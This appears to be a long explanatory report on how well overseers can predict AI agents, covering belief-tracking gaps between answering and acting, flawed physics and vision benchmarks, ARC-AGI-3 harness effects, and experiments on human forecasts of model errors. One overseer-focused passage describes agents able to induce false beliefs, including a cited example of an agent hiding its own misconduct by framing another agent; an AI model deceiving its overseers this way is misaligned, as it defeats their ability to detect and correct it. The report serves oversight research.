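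The way Juneja and colleagues made the hard set helps explain the difference. An AI agent wrote the tasks using earlier tasks as examples, and for the hard set, 90 percent of those examples were tasks that current models had failed. This selected for failures of action but not for wrong answers about beliefs, which would produce such a gap even if models were generally no worse at acting than at answering questions about beliefs. The tasks are also harder to pass than the belief questions because a whole team must get everything right. The size of the gap on the hard set is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would appear in ordinary work.

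Juneja and colleagues examined 40 individual failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. One agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had put the object in the wrong one. Another kept asking a partner to do something in a room the partner could not enter.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) used a simpler game that also requires a model to act on what another player knows. Two copies of a model each play someone with a given profession. They see the same four words and have to pick the same one without communicating. Suppose one is a chef, the other is a carpenter, and the words are "saucepan", "chisel", "board" and "music". If each knows the other's profession, the sensible choice is "board", which suits both. If only the chef knows both professions, the chef should pick "chisel", because the carpenter has no reason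 to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's profession, both should pick the neutral word, "music".

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choices in nearly all games of the first two kinds. The other 13 models were much smaller. When only one player knew both professions, most of them succeeded in 20 to 30 percent of games, whereas two players choosing at random would both pick the right word about 6 percent of the time. Most failures happened because the better-informed player chose its own word or the shared one, as if the other player had the same information. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to think about what its partner knew.

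Rocca and colleagues, who work at Google, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the ten scenarios and judge the models' reasoning. That could have favored Gemini, although its wins depended only on whether the two words matched. They tested no leading model from another company, so the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the other models may reflect little more than model size.

### When the gap disappears

The best direct comparison of answering questions about beliefs and acting to change them is *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026). The researchers asked models to give characters particular beliefs by controlling what the characters saw. For example, to make a hotel guest believe that a clock is in a cupboard when it isn't, a model could send the guest into the room, put the clock in the cupboard, send the guest out and then remove the clock.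 Some goals involved beliefs about beliefs, and some tasks combined up to three goals, all of which had to hold at the end. For every task, the researchers also wrote a matching story with questions about what the characters believed.

Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people did the same tasks with a click-and-drag interface. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent and was the only model to beat the people. The people's scores on false-belief tasks were close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The human group was somewhat select because participants first had to pass two simple tasks.

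On false-belief tests, GPT-5 completed tasks about as well as it answered the matching questions, with no significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had a large gap, with odds of completing a task about an eighth of its odds of answering the questions correctly. At that ratio, a model that answered 90 percent of the questions correctly would complete about 53 percent of the tasks.

The setting also affected all the models' success more than it affected people's. The researchers placed the same goals in a hotel, a hospital, a military base, a government building and a wedding reception. Changing the names of the rooms and objects should make no difference to someone who understands the task. An overseer who had watched an agent work well in a hotel would have less reason to expect the same in a hospital than if the worker were human.

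Strategic games also suggest that GPT-5 can use what it infers about others. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests of models run between August and October 2025. In one game, the player is an employee who decides each round whether to work or shirk, while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employer is a computer program that adapts to what the employee seems to expect, so the employee does best by anticipating its reaction. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points per round, not significantly different from the score of the 67 human players. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned between 14.2 and 18.5.

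These three models did much better when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. GPT-4.1 reached 27.8 points, matching people. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points even though most of its predictions were wrong, so a higher score in this game does not always mean a better understanding of the opponent. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and outperformed people.

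### What the gap means for an overseer

Suppose a household robot, rather than Ben, moves Anna's keys from the drawer to the hook in the hall while she is in the garden. When Ben asks where Anna thinks they are, the robot correctly answers "in the drawer". Ben then expects it to tell her about the move. But a robot that can state people's beliefs without using them when deciding what to say might instead ask her to "bring the keys from the usual place", meaning the hook. Similarly, a software agent might move a shared file, correctly describe a colleague's outdated belief about its location when asked, and then send the colleague instructions that make sense only to someone who knows about the move.

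If an agent's answers don't match its behavior, questioning it in advance would make its overseer more confident in the wrong prediction, so overseers also need to see what it does when someone else lacks information.

But the errors follow a pattern. In the stories about Mary and Emily and in the word game, models mostly behaved as if others had the same information they did. An overseer can plan for this, for instance by having the harness prompt the agent to state what each person knows before it sends a message. Similar reminders worked well in *SimpleToM*, at least for predicting what people would do. The overseer would have to check each model first, though, because o3-mini made the opposite kind of error, and reminding such a model that people may be mistaken could make it worse.

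Some models tested in 2026 still had the gap, but it depended heavily on the task. GPT-5 had a wide gap in the supermarket stories but no significant gap when it controlled what characters saw. GPT-5.4 had a gap in the hard household tasks but not in the standard ones. These studies did not test any model as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot show whether the newest agents have the same weakness.

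Closing the gap would not always make an agent easier to oversee. An agent that can give a hotel guest a false belief by choosing what the guest sees could do the same to its overseer. Slater and colleagues give the example of an agent that hides its own misconduct by making evidence against another agent easy to find. They found that all the models, like people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. But GPT-5 succeeded on these tasks, so an overseer cannot assume that a capable agent will be bad at deception.

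## How far the test scores can be trusted

A model can score well without having the expectation being tested, or have it and still score badly because of faulty questions, poor grading or its harness. Several studies from 2026 examined the tests and found examples of each.

### Where the surprise comes from

A model that expects walls to be solid should make its largest errors at the wall, just as a ball passes through it. The usual surprise score can't show whether the largest errors are there, because it averages errors over the whole picture. The model's encoder combines information from across the clip, so an impossible event at the wall also slightly changes the encoder's output for patches everywhere else. Over hundreds of patches, these small changes can add up to more than the large change at the wall.

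Xu and Cai therefore calculated the score in two ways. For each pair of videos, they found the first frame in which the key object looks different in the two versions, then marked the patches where it differs. Their global score averages the error over every patch from that frame on, and their local score uses only the marked patches. A score is correct on a pair if it is higher for the impossible video. They applied both scores to 150 pairs, using a small V-JEPA model partway through its training on video from head-mounted cameras worn by babies and young children.

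| | Local score right | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Global score right | 47 pairs | 19 pairs |
| Global score wrong | 24 pairs | 60 pairs |

The local score was right on 71 pairs (47 percent) and the global score on 66 (44 percent). Although these totals are close, the two scores disagreed on 43 pairs (28.7 percent). On 19 of the 66 pairs where the global score was right, the model's error at the place where the impossible event happened was no higher for the impossible video than for the possible one. In one of these pairs, the global score was 0.0007 and the local score was −0.0318, so a tester with only the global score would have concluded that the model detected the event.

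Both totals are below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so this model probably knew little about physics, and much of the disagreement between the two scores may be noise. The scores agreed on about 89 percent of pairs before training, 59 percent at the lowest point, and 89 percent again at the end. Since an untrained network can reach 89 percent, agreement alone doesn't show that a model understands physics.

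The results for fully trained models are more worrying. On continuity, a V-JEPA model trained on another collection of baby-camera videos scored about 80 percent globally but only 54 percent locally. A much larger model trained on two million ordinary videos scored about 68 percent globally and 73 percent locally. The baby-camera model seems to grasp continuity better if judged by the global scores, but its local score is close to chance.

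Local scores can also mislead. If a moving object vanishes, the marked patches show only background, which may be easier to predict than the object. Xu and Cai suspect that something like this explains why the error was lower for the impossible event in some pairs, but they have not tested this. A high global score is more convincing when the local score is also high.

### Answers that the wording gives away

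A multimodal model can answer a question about a video without using the video. If the question mentions an apple and a broken stalk, "it falls" is a safe answer. *ChronoPhyBench* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works. Models answered thousands of questions about real videos of physical events, first with the video and then without it. In a third condition, they were given the video with text changed to contradict it, and they were supposed to point out the mistake. For example, the text might say a train moves from right to left when it moves from left to right.

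| Model | With video | Without video | Text contradicts video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.4% | 93.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 90.0% | 48.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 90.1% | 85.2% | 44.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 84.7% | 78.6% | 44.7% |

Without the video, every model's score fell by only three to six points, so models can get nearly all of the answers from the wording alone. A score of 98 percent on these questions is therefore very weak evidence that a model understands what it sees. A model that can answer without the video may still use it, though. When the text and video conflicted, the open models lost between 28 and 46 points but GPT-5.4 lost fewer than five, so it apparently did use the video. Zhu and colleagues write that leading commercial models often bypass visual reasoning, but these figures don't support that for GPT-5.4,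 the only commercial model in the comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also designed two tasks in which the wording should be little help. In one, the model sees the start of an event and chooses the next frame. In the other, it puts shuffled frames in order. GPT-5.4 had answered 98.2 percent of the ordinary questions correctly, but it chose the right frame out of six only 37.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for guessing. GPT-5.5 chose the right frame 70.5 percent of the time. No model put four frames in the right order more than 46.5 percent of the time, though guessing would succeed only about 4 percent of the time.

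A common mistake was to skip ahead. Shown a drop of water about to land, a model might choose the full splash instead of the moment when the drop first touches the surface. It seems able to identify the result of the fall but not to follow the event step by step. But Zhu and colleagues report no human scores for these tasks, and the models saw only eight frames from each video, so some of the sets may be ambiguous to people too. Guo and colleagues' test of everyday judgment is less open to this doubt, because people found its questions easy.

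*Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same bias using 400 AI-generated pictures that reverse the usual roles, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. The model chooses between a correct description of the picture and one with the usual roles. People were right 94.8 percent of the time and took less than four seconds on average. Four commercial models scored between 80.5 percent (GPT-5.4) and 89.3 percent (Grok 4.3). Eight small open models that answer immediately scored between 33 and 48 percent. Most of them did clearly worse than guessing, which would happen if they tended to pick the description with the usual roles.

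Open models that reason before answering scored higher, at 55 to 68 percent, but some made a new kind of mistake, rejecting what the picture showed on the grounds that it could not happen.

The models got many questions wrong even though they had seen what was in the picture. Ling and colleagues asked each model to describe the picture, then had three stronger models answer the question from the description alone. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 38 percent of the questions correctly, while the stronger models answered 76 percent correctly from its descriptions. It had often recognized who was feeding whom but still chose the ordinary sentence.

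Every picture in the test reverses the usual roles, so the stranger sentence is always correct, and a model that always chose it could score 100 percent without using the pictures. A high score therefore does not prove that a model relies on the pictures, although a low score is good evidence of a bias toward the usual. This flaw also weakens a training result. Ling and colleagues trained two small models on 240 of the pictures, and the models' accuracy on the rest rose from about 41 to 58 percent, but they may have learned either to use the pictures better or just to pick the stranger sentence. Concept hacking avoids this problem because it scores each altered picture together with its original.

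A bias toward the usual is hard for an overseer to notice, because it causes errors only in unusual scenes. A kitchen robot with this bias could work well for months, then reach for the rack where ladles normally hang even though its camera shows the ladle in the sink. But the errors are consistently toward the usual, so an overseer who knew about the bias could predict where the robot would reach.

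### Faulty questions and faulty grading

Shortcuts inflate models' scores, but mistakes in a benchmark often lower them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (September 2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists check six benchmarks of university and research-level physics. The clearest before-and-after comparison is for a set of 50 questions on condensed matter theory, which deals with materials such as superconductors. After the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent under the same grading method.

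The faults were often simple. A question on another benchmark required an energy to three decimal places but left out a definition, and the two usual conventions for it give answers that differ by a factor of four. In a problem about a rope around some balls, each of weight *P*, the model gave the tension as *P*/(3√6). The official answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity, but the automatic grader gave the model no credit.

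The experts traced 308 apparent errors across all six benchmarks to their causes. They attributed 194 to the question or the official answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. These counts make the models look somewhat better than they are, because on four of the benchmarks the experts reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any faulty official answer that matched the model's.

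Removing questions that a model got wrong also raises its score automatically. On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent while the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. The first score amounts to about 95 correct answers, which would be 82 percent of 116, so the removal of questions could account for the entire rise. The condensed matter result is more reliable because nearly all of its questions remained.

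This lesson applies only partly to tests of intuitive physics and psychology. Many of these tests ask for a yes or no or a choice between two videos, so a grader is unlikely to reject a correct answer because it is worded differently. Ordinary people can also check the answers. On IntPhys 2, people's majority votes nearly always matched the official answers, so unless people share the same mistakes, only a few percent of the official answers can be wrong. That few errors cannot explain why most models scored close to chance. Research-level physics tests lack this check because only specialists can tell whether a question makes sense.

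The lesson does apply to tests without human scores, such as the frame tasks in *ChronoPhyBench* and some altered false-belief tests. An answer marked wrong on these tests may reflect a reasonable reading of an unclear question. Grading could also affect scores on tests where models answer in their own words, such as Guo and colleagues'.

### What the harness can hide

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers allowed the games to rely only on core knowledge priors. A prior is an expectation that a mind or model has before it sees the evidence in a situation. The permitted priors are that objects persist and can move, collide or hide one another, that some objects pursue goals, and that basic geometry and physics apply, such as inside and outside, gravity and bouncing. The games contain no letters,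 numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go".

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only games that at least two finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

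The score depends on how many actions an agent takes. For each level the agent completes, the tester divides the human baseline by the agent's number of actions and squares the result. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 20, the level score is (10/20)² = 25 percent. If the agent takes 100, the score is 1 percent. An agent can earn slightly more than 100 percent on a level by beating the baseline, but not on a whole game.

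Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40 percent. If it takes four times as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it scores only 2.5 percent. An agent can therefore score near zero even if it understood enough of the game to pass three of its five levels.

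At first, all the leading models scored below 1 percent, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50 percent. The official tests deliberately used a plain setup, without tools or strategies designed for the games. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent in the plain setup and 97.1 percent with a handcrafted harness. In another game, it scored 0.0 percent with both. The foundation concluded that such harnesses mainly reflect their designers' ideas and do not carry over to unfamiliar games. But the first game shows that a model able to play a game could still score zero in the plain setup.

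A few months later, the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of play by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", which sounds like a gap in the model itself. OpenAI then examined its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8 percent on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of that model's confusion to the harness.

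The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarized long histories. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

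OpenAI sells the service that provides these settings, so it has an interest in the result. But ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer.

The effect was large for the next model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's September 2026 results on games that the foundation keeps private. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its best score with a harness that preserved its reasoning was 99.9 percent. Longer reasoning helped a lot with the standard harness, raising the score from 38.6 percent at the medium setting to 62.7 percent at the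 highest. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored above 98 percent at every setting from medium up.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent by December with a harness of the second kind. Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using an open-source system that can run offline.

The increase from 0.50 to 62.7 percent came mostly from better models, since both setups were plain, but the further increase to 99.9 percent came from the harness. Someone watching Astra under the standard harness might have concluded that it often lost track of how a game worked. The most useful score for an overseer is the one from the harness their own agent runs in. If that harness deletes the model's reasoning, a score of 99.9 percent from another setup will make the overseer too confident.

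### What near-perfect play reveals about priors

Astra's play looks like strong evidence that it has the priors the games depend on. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, and R&D World reports that it took 51.7 percent fewer moves per level on average. A player who did not expect objects to persist or block one another would presumably need extra moves to learn that they do.

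But the action count includes both exploring and carrying out a plan. Suppose a person needs 10 actions to learn a level's rules and 30 to finish it. An agent without the person's prior that blocks are solid might need 18 actions to learn the rules but, because it plans better, only 12 to finish. It would beat the person by 30 actions to 40 despite lacking that prior.

The games also don't require interpreting images, a step that causes models a lot of trouble elsewhere. According to OpenAI, the model receives each frame as text, so it does not have to judge depth or recognize a half-hidden object in a photograph. In October, a month after its near-perfect result on the games, Astra correctly answered only about half of Guo and colleagues' questions about ordinary photographs and videos. Either result alone would give a very misleading idea of how Astra might behave in a kitchen.

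Astra also seems to reach its results differently from people. ARC Prize observed that it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of symbolic rules, written as logical statements, and invented its own shorthand to track the game and plan its moves. Ullman and Tenenbaum have proposed that people use rough, automatic simulation.

Some predictions don't depend on the method. For example, an overseer can safely predict that Astra will finish a level. Written rules might even help, because a person can check a rule before the agent acts on it, which is difficult with an intuition. However, the harness behind the 99.9 percent score preserves reasoning that ARC Prize calls "opaque", so the overseer may not be able to read the rules in the setup where Astra plays best.

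The method matters more for predicting individual moves. An agent that needs about half as many moves as a person must often move differently, so an overseer who predicts its moves by imagining their own will often be wrong.

The difference between an agent's rule and human intuition also matters in new situations. Suppose a kitchen robot assumes that an object stays where the robot last recorded it. This rule works whenever someone shuts the ladle in a drawer. Then someone leaves the ladle in a pot on the stove and carries the pot out to the garden. A person knows without thinking that the ladle went with the pot, but the robot goes back to the stove. Until that day, the robot's rule and its overseer's intuition gave the same predictions, so its earlier success in the kitchen could not have revealed the difference.

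Nothing in the ARC-AGI-3 results suggests that Astra would make this mistake, and its rules may well cover containers. But Bellot and colleagues' analysis implies that a high score in one environment cannot rule out similar mistakes in another. ARC Prize measured how many actions Astra took, not whether anyone could predict them, so an agent could still match people's results while being harder to predict than a person.

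### Checking a claim about a prior

A reader who comes across a claim that some AI model has or lacks a prior can check these points:

- Find the exact model, the date, the reasoning setting and the harness. A claim about "video models" or "chatbots" in general is too vague to use.
- Look for human scores on the same questions in the same format. Without them, a low score may only mean that the questions are unclear.
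- Look for the score without the picture or video. If it is nearly as high, the test is mostly measuring what the wording gives away.
- Check that the test mixes ordinary cases with strange ones, so that a model can't succeed by always choosing the usual answer or always choosing the odd one.
- If the evidence is a surprise score, see whether the error rises at the time and place of the impossible event.
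- If the claim is that a model lacks the prior, find out whether the harness let it keep what it had seen and worked out. Then see whether the knowledge appears when someone asks in another way, such as by having the model describe the scene.
- If the claim is that a model has the prior, look for a test in which it had to act on the expectation as well as answer questions about it.
- If a score rose after experts corrected a benchmark, check how many questions they dropped, and whether they reviewed the answers that counted as right as well as those that counted as wrong.

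## Experiments on how well people predict AI behavior

Test scores measure what a model got right, but not whether people would have expected it. Several research teams have measured those expectations directly by asking people to predict a model's answers or bet money on them. Most of these experiments used chatbots that answer one question at a time, and many of those chatbots are now old.

### What people infer from one answer

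Someone who watches a chatbot solve a college physics problem will probably trust it with elementary arithmetic, but won't conclude anything about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalization function. The function takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns how likely a person thinks the model is to answer the second question correctly.

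They measured this function with an online survey. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples across 79 kinds of task, from law to keeping track of people who swap places. Each participant received $2.50 for 15 examples, regardless of how accurate their predictions were.

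For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. The changes that did occur were fairly regular. After training on the survey, BERT, a small language model from 2018, could tell an example where people had revised their estimate from one where they had not about 81 percent of the time.

People's inferences about AI models can follow regular patterns and still be wrong. In one example, participants saw a model correctly work out which positions three soccer players held after several swaps, and became more confident that it would answer a nearly identical question correctly. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, got the first question right and the second one wrong.

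Mistakes like this can make a more capable model worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who tries both might use the first model only for arithmetic and trust the second with all three subjects. If each subject has the same number of questions, the first model is right every time the user relies on it and the second is right only two thirds of the time, even though the second can answer everything the first can.

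To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues combined eight models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would believe. GPT-4 had the best score (0.569 out of 1) for a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, but the worst (0.379) for a user who requires 99 percent confidence.

This reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds. At the 99 percent threshold, the best of the eight models scored only 0.392, and nearly all of the score depends on how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. The scores imply that people would have given every model, large or small, roughly a 60 percent chance of answering those questions correctly. People were therefore overconfident in all eight models, and only slightly more so in GPT-4. The survey participants also did not choose which questions to give to a model.

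### Judging AI by what people find hard

People may make these mistakes because they assume that tasks are as hard for AI as they are for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. In their theory, people estimate a problem's difficulty for AI as λ times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its true difficulty for AI, where λ is the degree of projection. If λ is 0.5, a problem that rates 80 for humans and 20 for AI will seem to rate 50 for AI. In the theory, people also assume that a solver has a single level of ability, so they infer low ability from failure on an easy problem and high ability from success on a hard one.

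Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether math problems that are hard for people are also hard for ChatGPT, using 414 multiple-choice problems from international school tests. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got a problem wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for people. It failed about one problem in five at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people did not help predict whether ChatGPT would solve it.

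In the experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's results and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. They tried each problem themselves, then stated the chance that ChatGPT or the other person had solved it. They could earn 10 cents per prediction under a rule designed to reward honest probabilities.

Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90 percent chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65 percent chance of solving the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones. For every 10-point rise in human difficulty, forecasts fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.7 points for a person. The smaller drop for ChatGPT could mean that people partly project human difficulty onto it, or that they think machines are good at mathematics. Consistent with the second explanation, the most optimistic tenth of participants who predicted a person's results lowered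 their forecasts by 3.5 points for the same rise, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

Participants then learned whether ChatGPT had solved one other problem, and revised their forecast. They raised it more after a success if the problem was hard for people, and lowered it more after a failure if the problem was easy for people. With this version of ChatGPT, how hard people found the problem should have made no difference.

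### Whether easy tasks are safe

Projecting human abilities onto AI would do little harm if AI made its mistakes mainly on tasks that people find hard. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-4. The tasks were adding numbers, unscrambling words, naming the largest city near another, answering science questions and reorganizing information. The researchers rated each task's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on participants' estimates of the percentage of ordinary people who would fail it.

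Difficulty concordance measures how close a model comes to getting every task right up to some level of difficulty and every harder task wrong. If success falls along an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is *x*, the concordance score is 100*x*/(*x* + 1), so a slope of 1 gives 50 and a slope of 4 gives 80. This measure is stricter than correlation, because a model whose success rate declines gently from the easiest tasks to the hardest can show a strong correlation with difficulty while giving its user no clear point where errors begin.

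How difficult a task was for humans helped predict the models' errors, because success fell as difficulty rose in nearly every case. But the models had almost no range of easy tasks that they completed without errors. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard tasks, and no LLaMA model reached 60 percent success even at the easiest level. Newer models also declined to answer less often, and instead more often gave answers that were plausible but wrong.

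When Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether models' answers were correct, people reliably caught errors only in easy additions and many of the word puzzles, where checking is simple. A person who trusts a model on easy tasks may therefore neither expect an error nor notice it.

These models are old, and the evidence on newer ones comes from narrower studies. In hand-picked examples from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". *The Shared Word* (2026) makes a more systematic comparison, using Dutch word puzzles sorted by difficulty based on three human judgments. The table shows how often models solved them.

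| Human judgments that were right | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 46.5% | 72.5% |
| One | 45.4% | 63.5% | 90.4% |
| Two | 62.6% | 75.8% | 93.4% |
| All three | 78.1% | 87.4% | 95.3% |

Puzzles that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, but the gap between the hardest and easiest groups fell from 46 points for GPT-4o to 23 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting. That model still failed about one in twenty of the puzzles that people found easy.

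Models can fail nearly every question on a visual test that people find easy. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require careful looking, such as counting the separate connected pieces in an image. In July, three people averaged 96.1 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5 percent. An overseer who knew about such consistent failure would find it easy to predict. The failures in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) are less obvious. Models solved famous puzzles but tended to fail trivial versions of them, which would surprise someone who had seen a model solve the original.

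Stronger models may also resemble people less. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared 142 people with 46 models on everyday questions about cause and effect. People answered 71 percent correctly, GPT-5.2 87 percent and DeepSeek R1 90 percent, but these two models' answers followed people's less closely. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) studied deliberately confusing computer code. Small reasoning models did somewhat worse on the tasks that people found hard, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.47, while small models without reasoning training showed almost no such relationship.

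*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) suggests that the length of a model's reasoning can mislead an overseer who uses it to judge whether the model is likely to fail. As the models reasoned more, the length of their reasoning increasingly followed how hard people found a problem rather than how likely the model was to fail.

### How strange mistakes affect trust

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey is usually accurate but sometimes answers the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about the best brand of baby food are both useless, but the first is understandable and the second is strange.

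The researchers found pairs of real conversations whose answers parents had rated equally useless, but one much more reasonable than the other. They showed the reasonable answers to 451 current or expecting parents and the strange ones to 454. The strange answers lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80 percent more than the reasonable ones did. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles. The chatbot was chosen by 39 percent of those who had seen strange answers and 49 percent of the others. Few participants used the chatbot later, about 6 people (1.3 percent) in the first group and 15 (3.3 percent) in the second.

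*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a tool that draws diagrams. The researchers expected to find the same aversion and registered their predictions in advance. They recruited 577 US adults, who each watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and earned 10 cents for each correct guess about whether it would succeed. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

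Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool, so it made sense to bid exactly what the chance seemed to be worth.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after the tool made one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25 cents, but this difference was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who rarely read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

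The results may differ because participants in the diagram experiment saw a summary of the tool's error rate, while Dewey's users had to guess their tool's quality from a few mistakes. Strange errors may matter less to someone who already knows how often a system fails. Anthis and colleagues suggest another reason, that people accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if the pattern is clear. Few people mind that a calculator can multiply huge numbers but cannot hold a conversation. In the diagram experiment, all the errors were at one end of a sequence from simple to complex, so the pattern was easy to notice. Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up in which errors depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label. Those errors would be more like those of the hospital robot that stalled at metal strips.

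The average bid is also a poor measure of how well people predicted the tool's behavior. The bidding round had two simple diagrams, four of medium difficulty and two complex ones. Someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for the complex ones, so their average could be the same as that of someone who had noticed no pattern. The experiment therefore shows that errors on easy tasks did not put most people off the tool, but it does not show whether they knew when it would fail.

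### Whether practice and explanations help

Practice could correct projection if people saw enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with two sets of mathematics problems, labeled blue and green. People solved 78 percent of the blue problems and 23 percent of the green ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. The best policy was to give blue problems to people and green ones to the AI. On an even mix, this would solve 72 percent of the problems, compared with 66 percent if the AI did them all.

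Participants made 60 choices, learning after each whether their pick had succeeded and earning a small bonus if it had. They then made a final choice for each color. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot; 55 percent of them ended with the best policy, and 34 percent chose the AI for every color. For another 58, the researchers described the AI as a "black box"; 73 percent ended with the best policy, and 15 percent chose the AI for every color. The human-like presentation seems to have encouraged people to judge the AI as they would a person.

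Many participants therefore reached the right policy, though the experiment does not show how many would have chosen it without practice. Conditions were also unusually helpful, with immediate feedback and only two kinds of problem, each with its own color. Overseers usually have to work out which features of a task matter, and Gans showed that learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways.

A model's explanation of its answer might save the overseer some of this work. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed people a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot", which was actually GPT-4. People then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the changed version whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car. Across 50 questions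 with seven variations each, people predicted better when they could also read GPT-4's explanation.

How much a model's explanations help people predict its behavior depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped users predict how a model would summarize news, but left much more room for improvement in predicting its medical suggestions.

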